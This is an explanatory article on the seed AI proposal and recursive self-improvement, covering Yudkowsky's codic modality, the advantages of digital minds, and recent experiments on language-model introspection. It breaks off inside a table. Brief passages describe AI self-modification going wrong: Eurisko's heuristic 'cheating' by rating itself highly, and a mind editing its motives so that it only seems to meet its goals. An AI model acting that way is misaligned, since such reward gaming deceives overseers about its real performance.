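# Self-understanding of source code as the engine of recursive self-improvement in seed AI proposals

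## What a seed AI was meant to be

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that begins below human intelligence, understands how it works, and uses that understanding to repeatedly rewrite itself into a more intelligent program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, coined the term and developed the proposal between 1998 and 2002, but it was never implemented. In the later years of that work, he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

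*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, hereafter "the 2002 paper") gives the fullest statement of the seed AI idea, defining a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-modification is the easiest of these to achieve and is of little use alone. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of viruses that alter their own code to evade detection software but still do the same thing. Recursive self-improvement requires much more, because the system must be one that "gets better at getting better". Self-understanding is supposed to turn modification into improvement, because an AI that knows what one of its parts is for can look for changes that make the part do its job better.

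### Programs, source code and compilers

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Programmers write these instructions in a language such as C, which mixes English words with mathematical notation. The resulting text is called source code, and anyone with the right skills can read, copy and edit it. The computer's processor cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, in which every instruction is a number.

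An optimizing compiler also makes the program it compiles run faster. Suppose a payroll program calculates the same tax threshold separately for each of ten thousand employees. The compiler can make the machine calculate it once and reuse the answer, which produces the same payslips sooner. But the compiler has no representation of what a payslip is, so if the threshold is last year's, the faster program will still use it. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky writes that an optimizing compiler "tweaks assembly language but leaves the program constant" (assembly language is machine code in a form people can read).

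A compiler can be run on its own source code, but this does not make it a seed AI. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would reach zero. The faster compiler makes the same optimizations as the slower one in less time, but it cannot make any new kinds. A seed AI would have to be able, after each round, to find improvements it could not find before.

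### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might design better machines predates Yudkowsky's term for it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions of an "intelligence explosion", including those by the British statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and the mathematician John von Neumann in 1966. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Von Neumann considered automata, abstract self-operating machines, that build other automata. He held that those below a critical level of complexity can only produce automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can produce more complex ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research,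 came closer to the idea of self-understanding. In a passage that Yampolskiy dates to 1966, he expected rapid change once a machine "improves both itself and its model of itself".

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already smarter than every human, but Yudkowsky wanted to start earlier. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a seed AI as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky called Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own heuristics (rules of thumb for finding solutions), the best existing example of a seed AI. By 2002 he was more guarded, noting that the results of Lenat's programs were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Eurisko also showed how self-modification can go wrong. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*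 (Yudkowsky, 2001) reports that a piece of the program "cheated" by assigning itself a high value.

Yudkowsky wrote the idea down in response to an objection from Max More, a transhumanist philosopher. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued that human-level AI would lead at once to superhuman intelligence. More was sure that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. He recounted that he had tried to list the properties of a seed AI that would affect the answer, then realised that the list should be a document of its own.

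Yudkowsky's reply to More rested on a loop between intelligence, computing power, and efficiency, meaning how much intelligence a program gets out of a given amount of power. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, and a more intelligent AI can optimize its own code better, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again. He conceded that the loop does not guarantee a jump. All humans operate at roughly the same level, which might mark some universal bottleneck, and with the wrong balance of the three quantities an AI could stay at the human level for years. He thought ten years was the upper limit, but gave no calculation for that number.

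On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding A Transhuman AI*, a half-finished text of 210 kilobytes whose alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs". Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) followed on 18 May 2000. On 18 May 2001 he split the work into *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Creating Friendly AI*, which covered how to make such a system benevolent. He circulated a draft of the 2002 paper on 21 April 2002, and the paper was published in 2007 as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Temple University's online overview, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, treats that book as the beginning of the research field of the same name.

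The definition of a seed AI shifted slightly over time. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list reply of November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and described a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The one-sentence definition of 2002 refers to self-understanding in general and doesn't mention source code, though access to code remains central to the argument around it. Later summaries sometimes add a condition. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes the program as rewriting its source code "without human intervention". That fits at most the late stages of the proposal, since in the 2002 paper human programmers do nearly all the work at the start.

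### Five levels of organization

Most of the 2002 paper is a theory of what general intelligence consists of, and the seed AI proposal assumes it. Yudkowsky divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below.

- The bottom level is code: the source code and data structures that programmers work on directly, which correspond to neurons and their wiring in a person.
- Above it are sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing in people, which pick out features like edges and textures in raw input and which, in an AI, programmers could still write by hand.
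- Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse, so that someone who has the concept "red" can picture red grass.
- Thoughts are temporary structures that combine concepts, much as a sentence combines words.
- Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan and design.

Intelligence itself is not a sixth item, because Yudkowsky thinks it comes from all five working together. He illustrates the danger of skipping a level with a thought experiment about arithmetic. A computer adds two numbers by operating on the 32 binary digits of each. Researchers who did not know this might try to build an adding machine by storing facts, such as that two and two make four or that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. Their table would need eighteen billion billion entries. He suspects that much of early AI made the same mistake with concepts,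 storing statements about the world instead of building a process that generates them, as a mind would have.

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky calls programming "the art of translating thoughts into code". The finished program contains the programmer's solution to a problem but not the thinking that produced it. That is fine for most software, but a program meant to improve its own thinking has to relate its lowest level to its highest. It must see how a change in some routine alters the way it forms concepts, and whether that in turn leads to better plans. Yudkowsky calls this kind of self-understanding holonic, after "holon", a word for something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole.

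### The chain of claims

Yudkowsky's case for seed AI is spread over the last part of the 2002 paper. Put in order, it has five links.

1. The AI can reach its own code, to read it and to change it.
2. It can perceive that code, ideally through a built-in sense for program structure (the "codic modality") where a human programmer has to reason about symbols one at a time.
3. It understands what the code is for, from the job of a single routine up to that routine's contribution to the AI's intelligence.
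4. It uses this understanding to devise changes that do the job better, and installs them.
5. Some of those changes make it better at perceiving, understanding or devising, so that the next round starts from a stronger position.

The first link is nearly trivial for software. A self-compiling compiler has it but does not go on to improve itself. In 1998 Yudkowsky identified the third link as the hard one: "Understanding program architectures is the main requirement for rewriting your own program." He expected AI development to stall there and, once past that point, to continue without stalling again.

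The 2002 paper is more careful about what follows from understanding. An AI that can invent and test new algorithms may not invent good ones. Whether its algorithms are better than what its programmers would have written depends on each side's skill and the effort each spends at that point. So the fourth link can fail even if the third holds. Yudkowsky describes how the fifth can fail too. Suppose the AI improves one of its components, its programmers then make the AI as a whole more intelligent, and it improves that component again. This second round is a real gain from self-improvement, but it may be too small to lead to a third. If the AI has reworked only a few minor parts of itself, he expects such gains to be small compared with what the programmers achieve. The proposal requires each round to make enough new improvements possible to sustain the next, and he said that nobody knew at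 what point this would begin to happen without human help.

### General intelligence first

According to the 2002 paper, a seed AI starts to yield benefits only when there is already some intelligence for it to use. Readers often take self-improvement as a shortcut, in which one writes something simple that can improve itself and waits, but Yudkowsky writes that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He describes a chicken-and-egg problem. The weaker the AI, the smaller the parts of itself that it can understand, and it would do equally badly with any other complicated system. Without significant intelligence to begin with, it never gets past the level of an optimizing compiler.

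In a February 2002 message, *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his term for reliably beneficial to people. The project's first two milestones, which Yudkowsky (2001) set in *Milestones for GISAI*, fit that division because neither involves self-improvement. The first is that the parts work in isolation, and the second is that they work together to produce one thought, with every step arranged by the programmers in advance.

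Yudkowsky thought that once general intelligence exists, the rest would likely follow. If people can build an AI of roughly human ability, then people have solved the problem of writing its source code, and it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that an AI of human ability could never work on it. This is hard to dispute as far as it goes, but it leaves open whose ability the AI has to match. A team of specialists would have written the code, and an AI with only an ordinary person's ability would be little use to them. Yudkowsky answers that the AI need not equal its builders in everything. Compilers already outdo people at fine-tuning machine code because they never get bored and work through simple steps very quickly, and an AI might bring the same advantages to larger questions of design.

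The requirement of prior intelligence may also not be absolute. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky calls general cognition a prerequisite under the best strategy he knows, but adds that in theory it might not be needed, since evolution produced intelligence without having any. A year earlier, *Creating Friendly AI* had made this a rule for safety planning. A cautious revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer assumes ten times as much. Likewise, a cautious forecaster should assume that self-improvement cannot take off until an AI is close to human level, but anyone responsible for the AI's safety should assume that a self-modifying system could start building itself up with no general intelligence at all.

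## Access to one's own design as an advantage over the brain

Whether self-improvement starts early or late, Yudkowsky expects it to work better for a program than for a person, because people cannot access the machinery that does their thinking. Section 3.1 of the 2002 paper describes what a digital mind might gain from access to its own machinery, along with some advantages that come just from running on computers. Yudkowsky presents these as advantages of minds in general over human minds, and treats how likely anyone is to build such a mind as a separate question. He begins, however, with what people have that machines lack.

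### What people have that programs lack

Yudkowsky had no doubt that people had advantages over the AI of 2002. They were flexible general intelligences with years of experience of the world, an enormous stock of evolved machinery, and about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) working in parallel. He thought people would probably have four more advantages over any AI built on the hardware then in prospect. The brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer. Neurons have built-in support for recognizing and completing patterns, which would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Evolution had put more work into the simpler levels of the brain's design than a programming team of reasonable size could put into an AI. And human minds have a long record of working, which a new design would lack.

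Computer programs are fast and don't get bored, as compilers show. They also don't lose their place in a long task, and people can reconfigure every part of them. Yudkowsky warned that a real AI might not inherit any of these advantages, since it would be a computer program only in the sense that a person is a collection of cells. Language models support his warning. For example, they can get a sum wrong even though the chip they run on performs billions of correct calculations to produce the answer.

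### How each advantage would work

People can think about their own thoughts, but not about individual neurons. Yudkowsky writes that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus (a part of the brain that forms memories) encoding it. People also can't observe how their attention is allocated or how practice turns into skill. A program could observe such processes in itself, because a computer can log every step it executes. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary AI, Aisa, that records when it uses each of its rules of thumb and what happens next. From this it learns to predict which rule it will use in a given situation and how well the rule will work. It might then find that extra processing time for one subprocess produces useful ideas on a certain type of problem, and start giving it that time whenever such a problem comes up. Aisa can do this without reading its source code, using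 only a log of its own decisions.

Because computers can save and restore an exact copy of a program's state, a program could copy itself, change one routine in the copy, run both versions on the same problems and keep the better one. Someone trying to change a habit has no unchanged copy of their brain to compare with and cannot restore its earlier state. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, imagines a mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification, putting them through long and intensive tests, and deleting those whose changes did harm or made no difference. As evidence that better code can bring large gains, he cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better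 algorithms for about 43,000.

A digital mind could also add hardware. Yudkowsky compares this with human evolution, in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, grew about sixfold relative to other primates over five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years, and a project with new funding could buy the hardware sooner. He prefers one large mind to several small ones, because one person has a much greater advantage over six chimpanzees than six people have over one person.

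Extra processors do not always make a mind faster, though. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 20 times faster, and adding more can't raise the speedup above 20 times. Sotala suggests that the extra processing power might instead act like a larger working memory, letting the mind consider more at once.

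Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 200 sequential steps a second, however many neurons take part. Computer chips in 2002 could execute billions. The chips' speed helps only with work that consists of many simple steps in a row. Yudkowsky treats each synaptic signal as roughly one arithmetic operation, so on his figures a brain with all its synapses firing at the maximum rate would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second. A single processor doing a billion a second would need about 230 days to reproduce that one second. He therefore mainly expects simple, routine deliberation to run much faster than in people. An entire mind might run faster too, but only with enough hardware or a very efficient design.

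The last main advantage is freedom from what Yudkowsky calls evolutionary misoptimizations, traits that helped our ancestors reproduce but get in the way of what people want now. If people could modify their own source code, he writes, they would "eat Hershey's lettuce bars" and turn down their boredom at tax time. Sotala warns that a mind that can edit its motives might edit them so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, and afterwards it may not want to repair the damage. Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic was a small case of the same problem.

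Yudkowsky's list also includes new senses, such as one for perceiving code, and designs that evolution never reached because it cannot make several coordinated changes at once.

### Two later lists

Sotala (2012) sorts the advantages into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and human handicaps that a digital mind might avoid. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list seven advantages. The three lists overlap a good deal.

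| Advantage | Yudkowsky | Sotala | Muehlhauser and Salamon |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hardware | Adding and absorbing hardware | Superior processing power | Increased computational resources |
| Faster sequences of steps | Massive serialism | Superior serial power | Communication speed, serial depth |
| Observing its own workings | Introspective perception and manipulation | No separate entry | No separate entry |
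| Changing its own design | Recursive self-enhancement | Better algorithms, new mental modules, modifiable motives | Editability |
| Copying | No separate entry | Copyability, transfer of skills | Duplicability |
| Working together | Agglomerativity (sharing thoughts and skills directly) | Perfect co-operation, superior communication | Goal coordination |
| Avoiding human flaws | Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations | Freedom from human biases | Improved rationality |

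Only Yudkowsky gives introspection an entry of its own. Sotala instead says that a mind must know its own architecture "well enough to know what modifications are sensible" before it changes itself. Developers could build an AI to be easy to understand, and the AI could even read its own design documents. A digital copy of a human brain would have a harder time understanding itself, especially if neuroscientists had not yet worked out how the brain functions.

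Sotala is also more explicit about what the advantages depend on. Copying needs only enough hardware, but nearly all the others, apart from raw speed, require a mind that is easy to modify. He gives two reasons to doubt that minds will be. The first comes from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued that intelligent behaviour may emerge from many interacting parts in a way that nobody can derive from the rules governing each part. An AI could then still improve by trying out related designs, but more slowly. The second is that general intelligence may have no compact theory comparable to relativity in physics, and may instead be a collection of special tricks. In that case, improving a mind could be slow and difficult even for an AI with full access to its own design.

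### Four kinds of access

Yudkowsky describes these minds as having "physical access to their own code". The phrase covers four things an AI may have: permission to open the files that contain its design, the ability to take in their contents, the ability to explain what each part does and why it is there, and the ability to change a part and get the result it predicted.

In a well-written conventional program, these four usually occur together. The code is text in a file, names and comments tell a reader what each routine is for, and a reader who knows that can usually foresee the effect of an edit. In a neural network, some of the four can be present without the others. A neural network is a program that turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Its code is short, and a basic version fits in a few hundred lines. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights,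 the numbers it multiplies by at each layer. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the output improves.

OLMo 3 32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights in 64 layers, is a convenient test case because its developers publish the weights from every stage of training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model, and give it a tool for opening its own weight file. Most leading commercial developers keep their weights private, so a model running on their servers can open its own file only if they let it.

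The model's 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary program can scan in minutes. But a language model takes in text, and the weights written out as text are far more than it can handle at once.

The weight file is hard to explain because it has no comments or named routines, and no programmer decided what any particular weight should be for. The model uses its weights for every word it produces, but this doesn't mean it has a description of them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws a comparison with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Language models do the first, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do the second.

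Developers can predictably change a network's behaviour without being able to explain much about how the network works. They show a trained network examples of the behaviour they want and let further training adjust the weights. They often get that behaviour, though they can't say how the new weights produce it and may not foresee side effects they haven't tested for. In Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, an AI understands what a part is for before improving it.

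### Can a language model observe its own states?

A network might not need to decode its weights if it could observe its own processing, as Aisa does. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether a model can report on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input using weights that stay the same after training. Even a model that could report all its activations accurately would still have to work out how its design produced them.

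Most of this work builds on an experiment that first appeared in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models made by his employer, Anthropic. He recorded a model's activations in response to the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words. The result was a vector, or list of numbers, that represented the concept. Next he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. He added the concept vector at one layer of the network on some trials and nothing on others. He counted an answer as a success only if it affirmed the injection, named the right concept, and was coherent. The model also had to report the injection before it mentioned the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own output.

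Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and at a well-chosen injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. To check whether the injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

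The model often failed to report weak injections. Strong ones caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the concept took over the answer. After he injected "vegetables", the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. It also did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for, as would usually be the case for an AI looking for faults in itself. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested awareness of the concept in 2 of 50 trials.

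Later studies have mostly narrowed the interpretation of Lindsey's result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. Singh and colleagues questioned what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four models with public weights frequently classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They conclude that the models were detecting general oddness. They could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because those weights are private,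 so his best performers might have done better.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have computed from its activations. In one experiment, the labels recorded whether stored knowledge or a contradictory statement in the prompt influenced the model more. Google's Gemma 3-27B had predicted one set of these labels with 48% accuracy, but a simple classifier that saw only two names from each example (such as "France" and "Rome") reached 57%. When the labels are predictable from the text, a model can get them right without any access to its own states.

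The largest negative result comes from Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered the internal processing of eight models from seven families, asked each whether anything had changed, and compared the answers with those from unaltered runs. He measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one. Across 11,216 pairs of runs in the main test, it was 0.5007, and guessing gives 0.5. The models' activations did contain information about the alterations, since a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, could tell altered from unaltered runs with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. In a third model, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's confidence in it was lower after an alteration.

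Ferrara then fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a specific task) to report this kind of alteration. It identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, even though the vectors used for the alterations had not appeared in its training. Developers can therefore give a model a form of self-observation through training, without knowing which weights to change. This ability covers only the type of event used in training, however, and Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

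Results also vary greatly with the details of the test. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which one it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The 32-billion-weight version was right 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer, and 37.7% when they made a change of the same relative strength at layer 6. They had picked the more favourable setting after trying several, so 89.6% is close to a best case. Still, a model can fail at one setting and do well at another, which is a reason not to read Ferrara's result as a general inability.

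The same study also shows that a high score may reflect little self-inspection. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations to find the altered sentence. The probe was right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, and 98.3% of the time early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that learns to read it has not necessarily learned to inspect anything else about itself.

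Training also affects the answers. In Lindsey's experiment, no base model (one trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant) scored better than its rate of false alarms. Rubin and colleagues report that Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that yes-or-no detection emerges during preference optimization, a later stage of training that favours the answers people prefer. But OLMo 3 learned to locate the altered sentence as a base model, without that stage, so different forms of self-report seem to develop separately.

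Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's processing that is available for report. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains their method, the Jacobian lens, which measures how each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the result as a reportable portion of the model's activity within a band of middle layers. The idea comes from a theory of the brain that they helped develop, in which only a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*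 (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture and turns curves into words without her noticing. If language models do have such a divide, they have access to something like their thoughts but not to the processes that produce them, a limitation that Yudkowsky expected digital minds to escape.

### Improving without reading everything

In 2022 Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that recursive self-improvement is "easier to get started in a clean mind than in a huge opaque model". By a clean mind he meant roughly what Yudkowsky had planned to build, a system whose parts have known purposes. He thought that self-improvement in opaque models might not matter until after the most dangerous period of AI development, though his best guess was that some self-modification would play a part. He still believed that a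 sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve far beyond human ability, which he said had always been the important conclusion, and he considered it secondary whether the AI started out as a seed AI.

Soares's remark is about an AI that improves by changing its own mind directly. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that an AI would not need access to all its code, because it could modify only a part of itself or create other agents to work for it. For example, an AI that is bad at chess could write an ordinary chess program and consult it to play well without changing its weights.

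A language model can also work on the code that produces language models. The programs that define a network's architecture, collect its training data and run its training are conventional software, with readable names and comments, so a model that can program can read and edit them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that AI companies already use their systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data for new systems. A model that improved the training program could produce a better successor without ever reading its own weights.

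Yudkowsky's AI would know why a change had made it more intelligent, and could use that knowledge to find the next one. A language model that edits a training program, like the human developers, can see that the new network does better on tests but can explain only a little of how. It also needs a training run to find out whether an idea works, whereas a seed AI could replace one routine and test it at once. And it has fewer ways to check that its successor has the same goals. Sotala mentions two methods that a self-modifying mind might use: trying to prove formally that a change leaves its goals alone, or making modified copies and testing them intensively. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for billions of weights whose purposes are mostly unknown, so only testing is left.

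## The proposed sense for program code

An AI that can open its own design files still has to understand them. Yudkowsky thought that people understand code poorly because they read it one line at a time and reason about each line. He wanted to give an AI a sense for code as direct as human sight, which he called a codic modality or codic cortex. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a mailing-list post of 24 May, describes it most concretely, and section 2.4 of the 2002 paper adds the theory behind it.

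### The model: layers of vision

Yudkowsky took the idea from research on human vision. The neuroscientist David Marr had described seeing as a series of stages, each producing something more abstract from the results of the one before. Early stages find edges in a pattern of light and dark, a middle stage works out how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces, and the last stages recognise solid objects. Marr called the middle stage "2½-D" because it covers only the surfaces a viewer can see, not whole objects in three dimensions. In a June 1999 post, Yudkowsky wrote that for an AI "we need 2.5D code".

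Each stage is simple because it starts from what earlier stages have found. The retina has about 105 million light-sensitive cells, but the nerve leaving it has only about a million fibres, so the retina does much of the sorting before any signal reaches the brain. Yudkowsky wanted an AI's senses to work in similarly gradual layers, because he expected an AI to form concepts more easily from many small steps than from one large, opaque one.

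A sense for code would be easier to start building than a sense of sight. Most of the complexity of human vision goes into reconstructing objects from the light they reflect, but a program's text is already an exact record of the program. The bottom layer could therefore be the code itself, and the designers could put all their effort into the layers above. Even so, Yudkowsky thought a sense for code would be harder to build than the other two he considered for a very early AI, which were for billiard balls and a Go board.

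### From a missing check to a whole program

Yudkowsky's example of a low-level feature is a missing check for a null pointer. A pointer is a number that tells a program where in memory to find a piece of data. A null pointer points to no data, and a program that tries to follow one usually crashes, so careful programmers check for null first. A person reading the code has to remember to look for the check. An AI with a codic modality would notice a missing check as people notice the edge of a table. It would also notice when a check is unnecessary because the code that supplies the pointer has already ruled out null.

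Higher layers would pick out features of larger pieces of code, such as modularity (how cleanly a program divides into separate parts). In a June 2000 post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could tell the styles of two programming languages, COBOL and Java, apart as easily as people tell a smooth texture from a wavy one.

He was not satisfied with the null-pointer example, because a check is either there or missing and he thought real perception was less clear-cut. To get closer to it, he suggested running each line of code on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. Suppose a line divides a total by a count to get an average. Across the 1,100 inputs, the result rises with the total, falls as the count grows, and fails when the count is zero. The AI would then have a rough picture of the line's behaviour without reasoning about division. A program of ten thousand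 lines needs 11 million such runs, which a processor that executes billions of steps a second can finish in about a second if the lines are simple.

Sampling can miss rare cases, though. If a line fails on only one of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, a thousand random inputs have about one chance in four million of including it. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) makes the general point that tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, so two programs that pass the same tests may still behave differently on the rest.

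A codic modality would perceive code, not write it, just as the visual cortex does not design skyscrapers. Yudkowsky's example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human programmer works out what each line does and builds an argument that the lines together play the game. Unless the program is very small, the programmer loses track of which lines support which part of the argument, and ends up thinking about what the code should do, which may differ from what it does. An AI with the new sense would see all the code and its higher-level features together, up to the limits of its working memory. It could then form a concept of tic-tac-toe that fits those features, and only after that imagine new code to fit the concept. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky expects the AI to imagine code by running the layers that detect features in reverse, so that they produce those features. He notes that picturing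 something activates the brain's primary visual area.

The sense would also not show what the code is for. People can see that a knife is sharp before they think about how sharpness is useful, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to perceive modularity without having modularity as a goal. He thought that understanding purpose would develop in stages and would be done by the higher levels of the mind.

### Why Deep Blue and a compiler do not qualify

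Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of possible positions. Yudkowsky denied that it had a sense for chess, because it extracted features only from individual boards and, as far as he understood its design, could not notice a pattern that recurred across the boards in its search. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov also lacked a chess sense and had only ordinary sight and very powerful concepts about what he saw on the board.

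He ruled out spreadsheets because, however well they represent a budget, nothing forms concepts from the data in them. Optimizing compilers come closer, as do decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code, because both work out facts about code that a codic modality would also need. For example, many compilers can establish that a pointer is never null, but their programmers decided in advance how to use that fact, usually to delete a redundant check. An AI with a codic modality could use it in any line of thought, such as wondering why a routine never receives a null pointer and whether other routines share the property.

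Yudkowsky held that a sense exists only as part of a larger mind. He argued that Deep Blue was not a sense, because a sense by itself is helpless and Deep Blue was not. He admitted that this doesn't follow by definition, though he thought it was true in practice. This requirement makes the proposal harder to test, because a test must find the right features inside a system and also show that the rest of the system uses them.

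### The blind painter

The 2002 paper compares a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to place one pixel at a time. Our ancestors did not need to program, so evolution gave people no special machinery for it. Yudkowsky also compares programmers to people who regain their sight after long blindness and have to reason consciously about what they see. He argues that neither vision nor code is abstract in itself, and that code seems abstract to us only because we have no sense for it.

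Yudkowsky takes the fragility of software as evidence. Changing one random bit of a running program usually does much more damage than a similar change to a neural network. He blames this partly on how people program, turning a high-level goal into code through a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the others. He also blames the design of computer chips, which would still affect an AI with the new sense.

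He concludes from this that an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming before it reached human-level general intelligence. The sense could cover the language programmers wrote the AI in, the internal languages of its own thought processes, and the machine code of its hardware. This matters for the seed AI proposal because an AI that is unusually good at programming and mediocre at everything else might still be able to improve itself.

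Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* calls the argument intuitively appealing but probably false. People have become far better programmers without any change to their brains. A few lines in a modern language now do what used to take a whole box of punched cards, and better algorithms have made scientific programs much faster. These gains came from new ideas, and the post finds no argument that changing the machinery of thought would work better. It also calls programming "AI-complete", meaning as hard as the whole problem of general intelligence. Computers are good at the bookkeeping in programming, but the difficult part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program has to model.

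This objection weakens the claim about timing more than the case for the sense itself. An AI could perceive every feature of the payroll program's code and still not know that the tax threshold had changed since last year. Yudkowsky had already conceded that perception is not design, so the blind-painter argument works only if programmers are limited mainly by poor perception. If they are limited mainly by a lack of good ideas or by ignorance of the world, an AI that sees code clearly would make fewer slips but would still need general intelligence to do better than they do.

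### The Fibonacci test

Yudkowsky's test of whether a sense is working comes from research on colour. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, since the way they reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions. Natural lighting, however, varies along only three: light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued that three channels are just enough to correct for changes in the light, so that a surface looks the same colour from noon to sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense is mainly for recognising that something is the same when its appearance changes. If you tilt a chess pawn, the image on your retina changes, but you see the same pawn at a different angle.

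For code, he asked what features an AI would have to extract to perceive two Fibonacci programs, one recursive and one iterative, as "the same piece of code". The Fibonacci sequence begins with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it:

F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2)

A recursive program calls itself, and here it simply follows the definition. An iterative program repeats a step in a loop. In the programming language Python, the two might look like this:

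```python
def fib_recursive(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib_recursive(n - 1) + fib_recursive(n - 2)

def fib_loop(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

In the loop version, a and b hold two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and each step moves both of them one place along the sequence.

| n | Recursive output | Loop output | Calls made by the recursion | Steps of the loop |
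|---|---|---|---|---|
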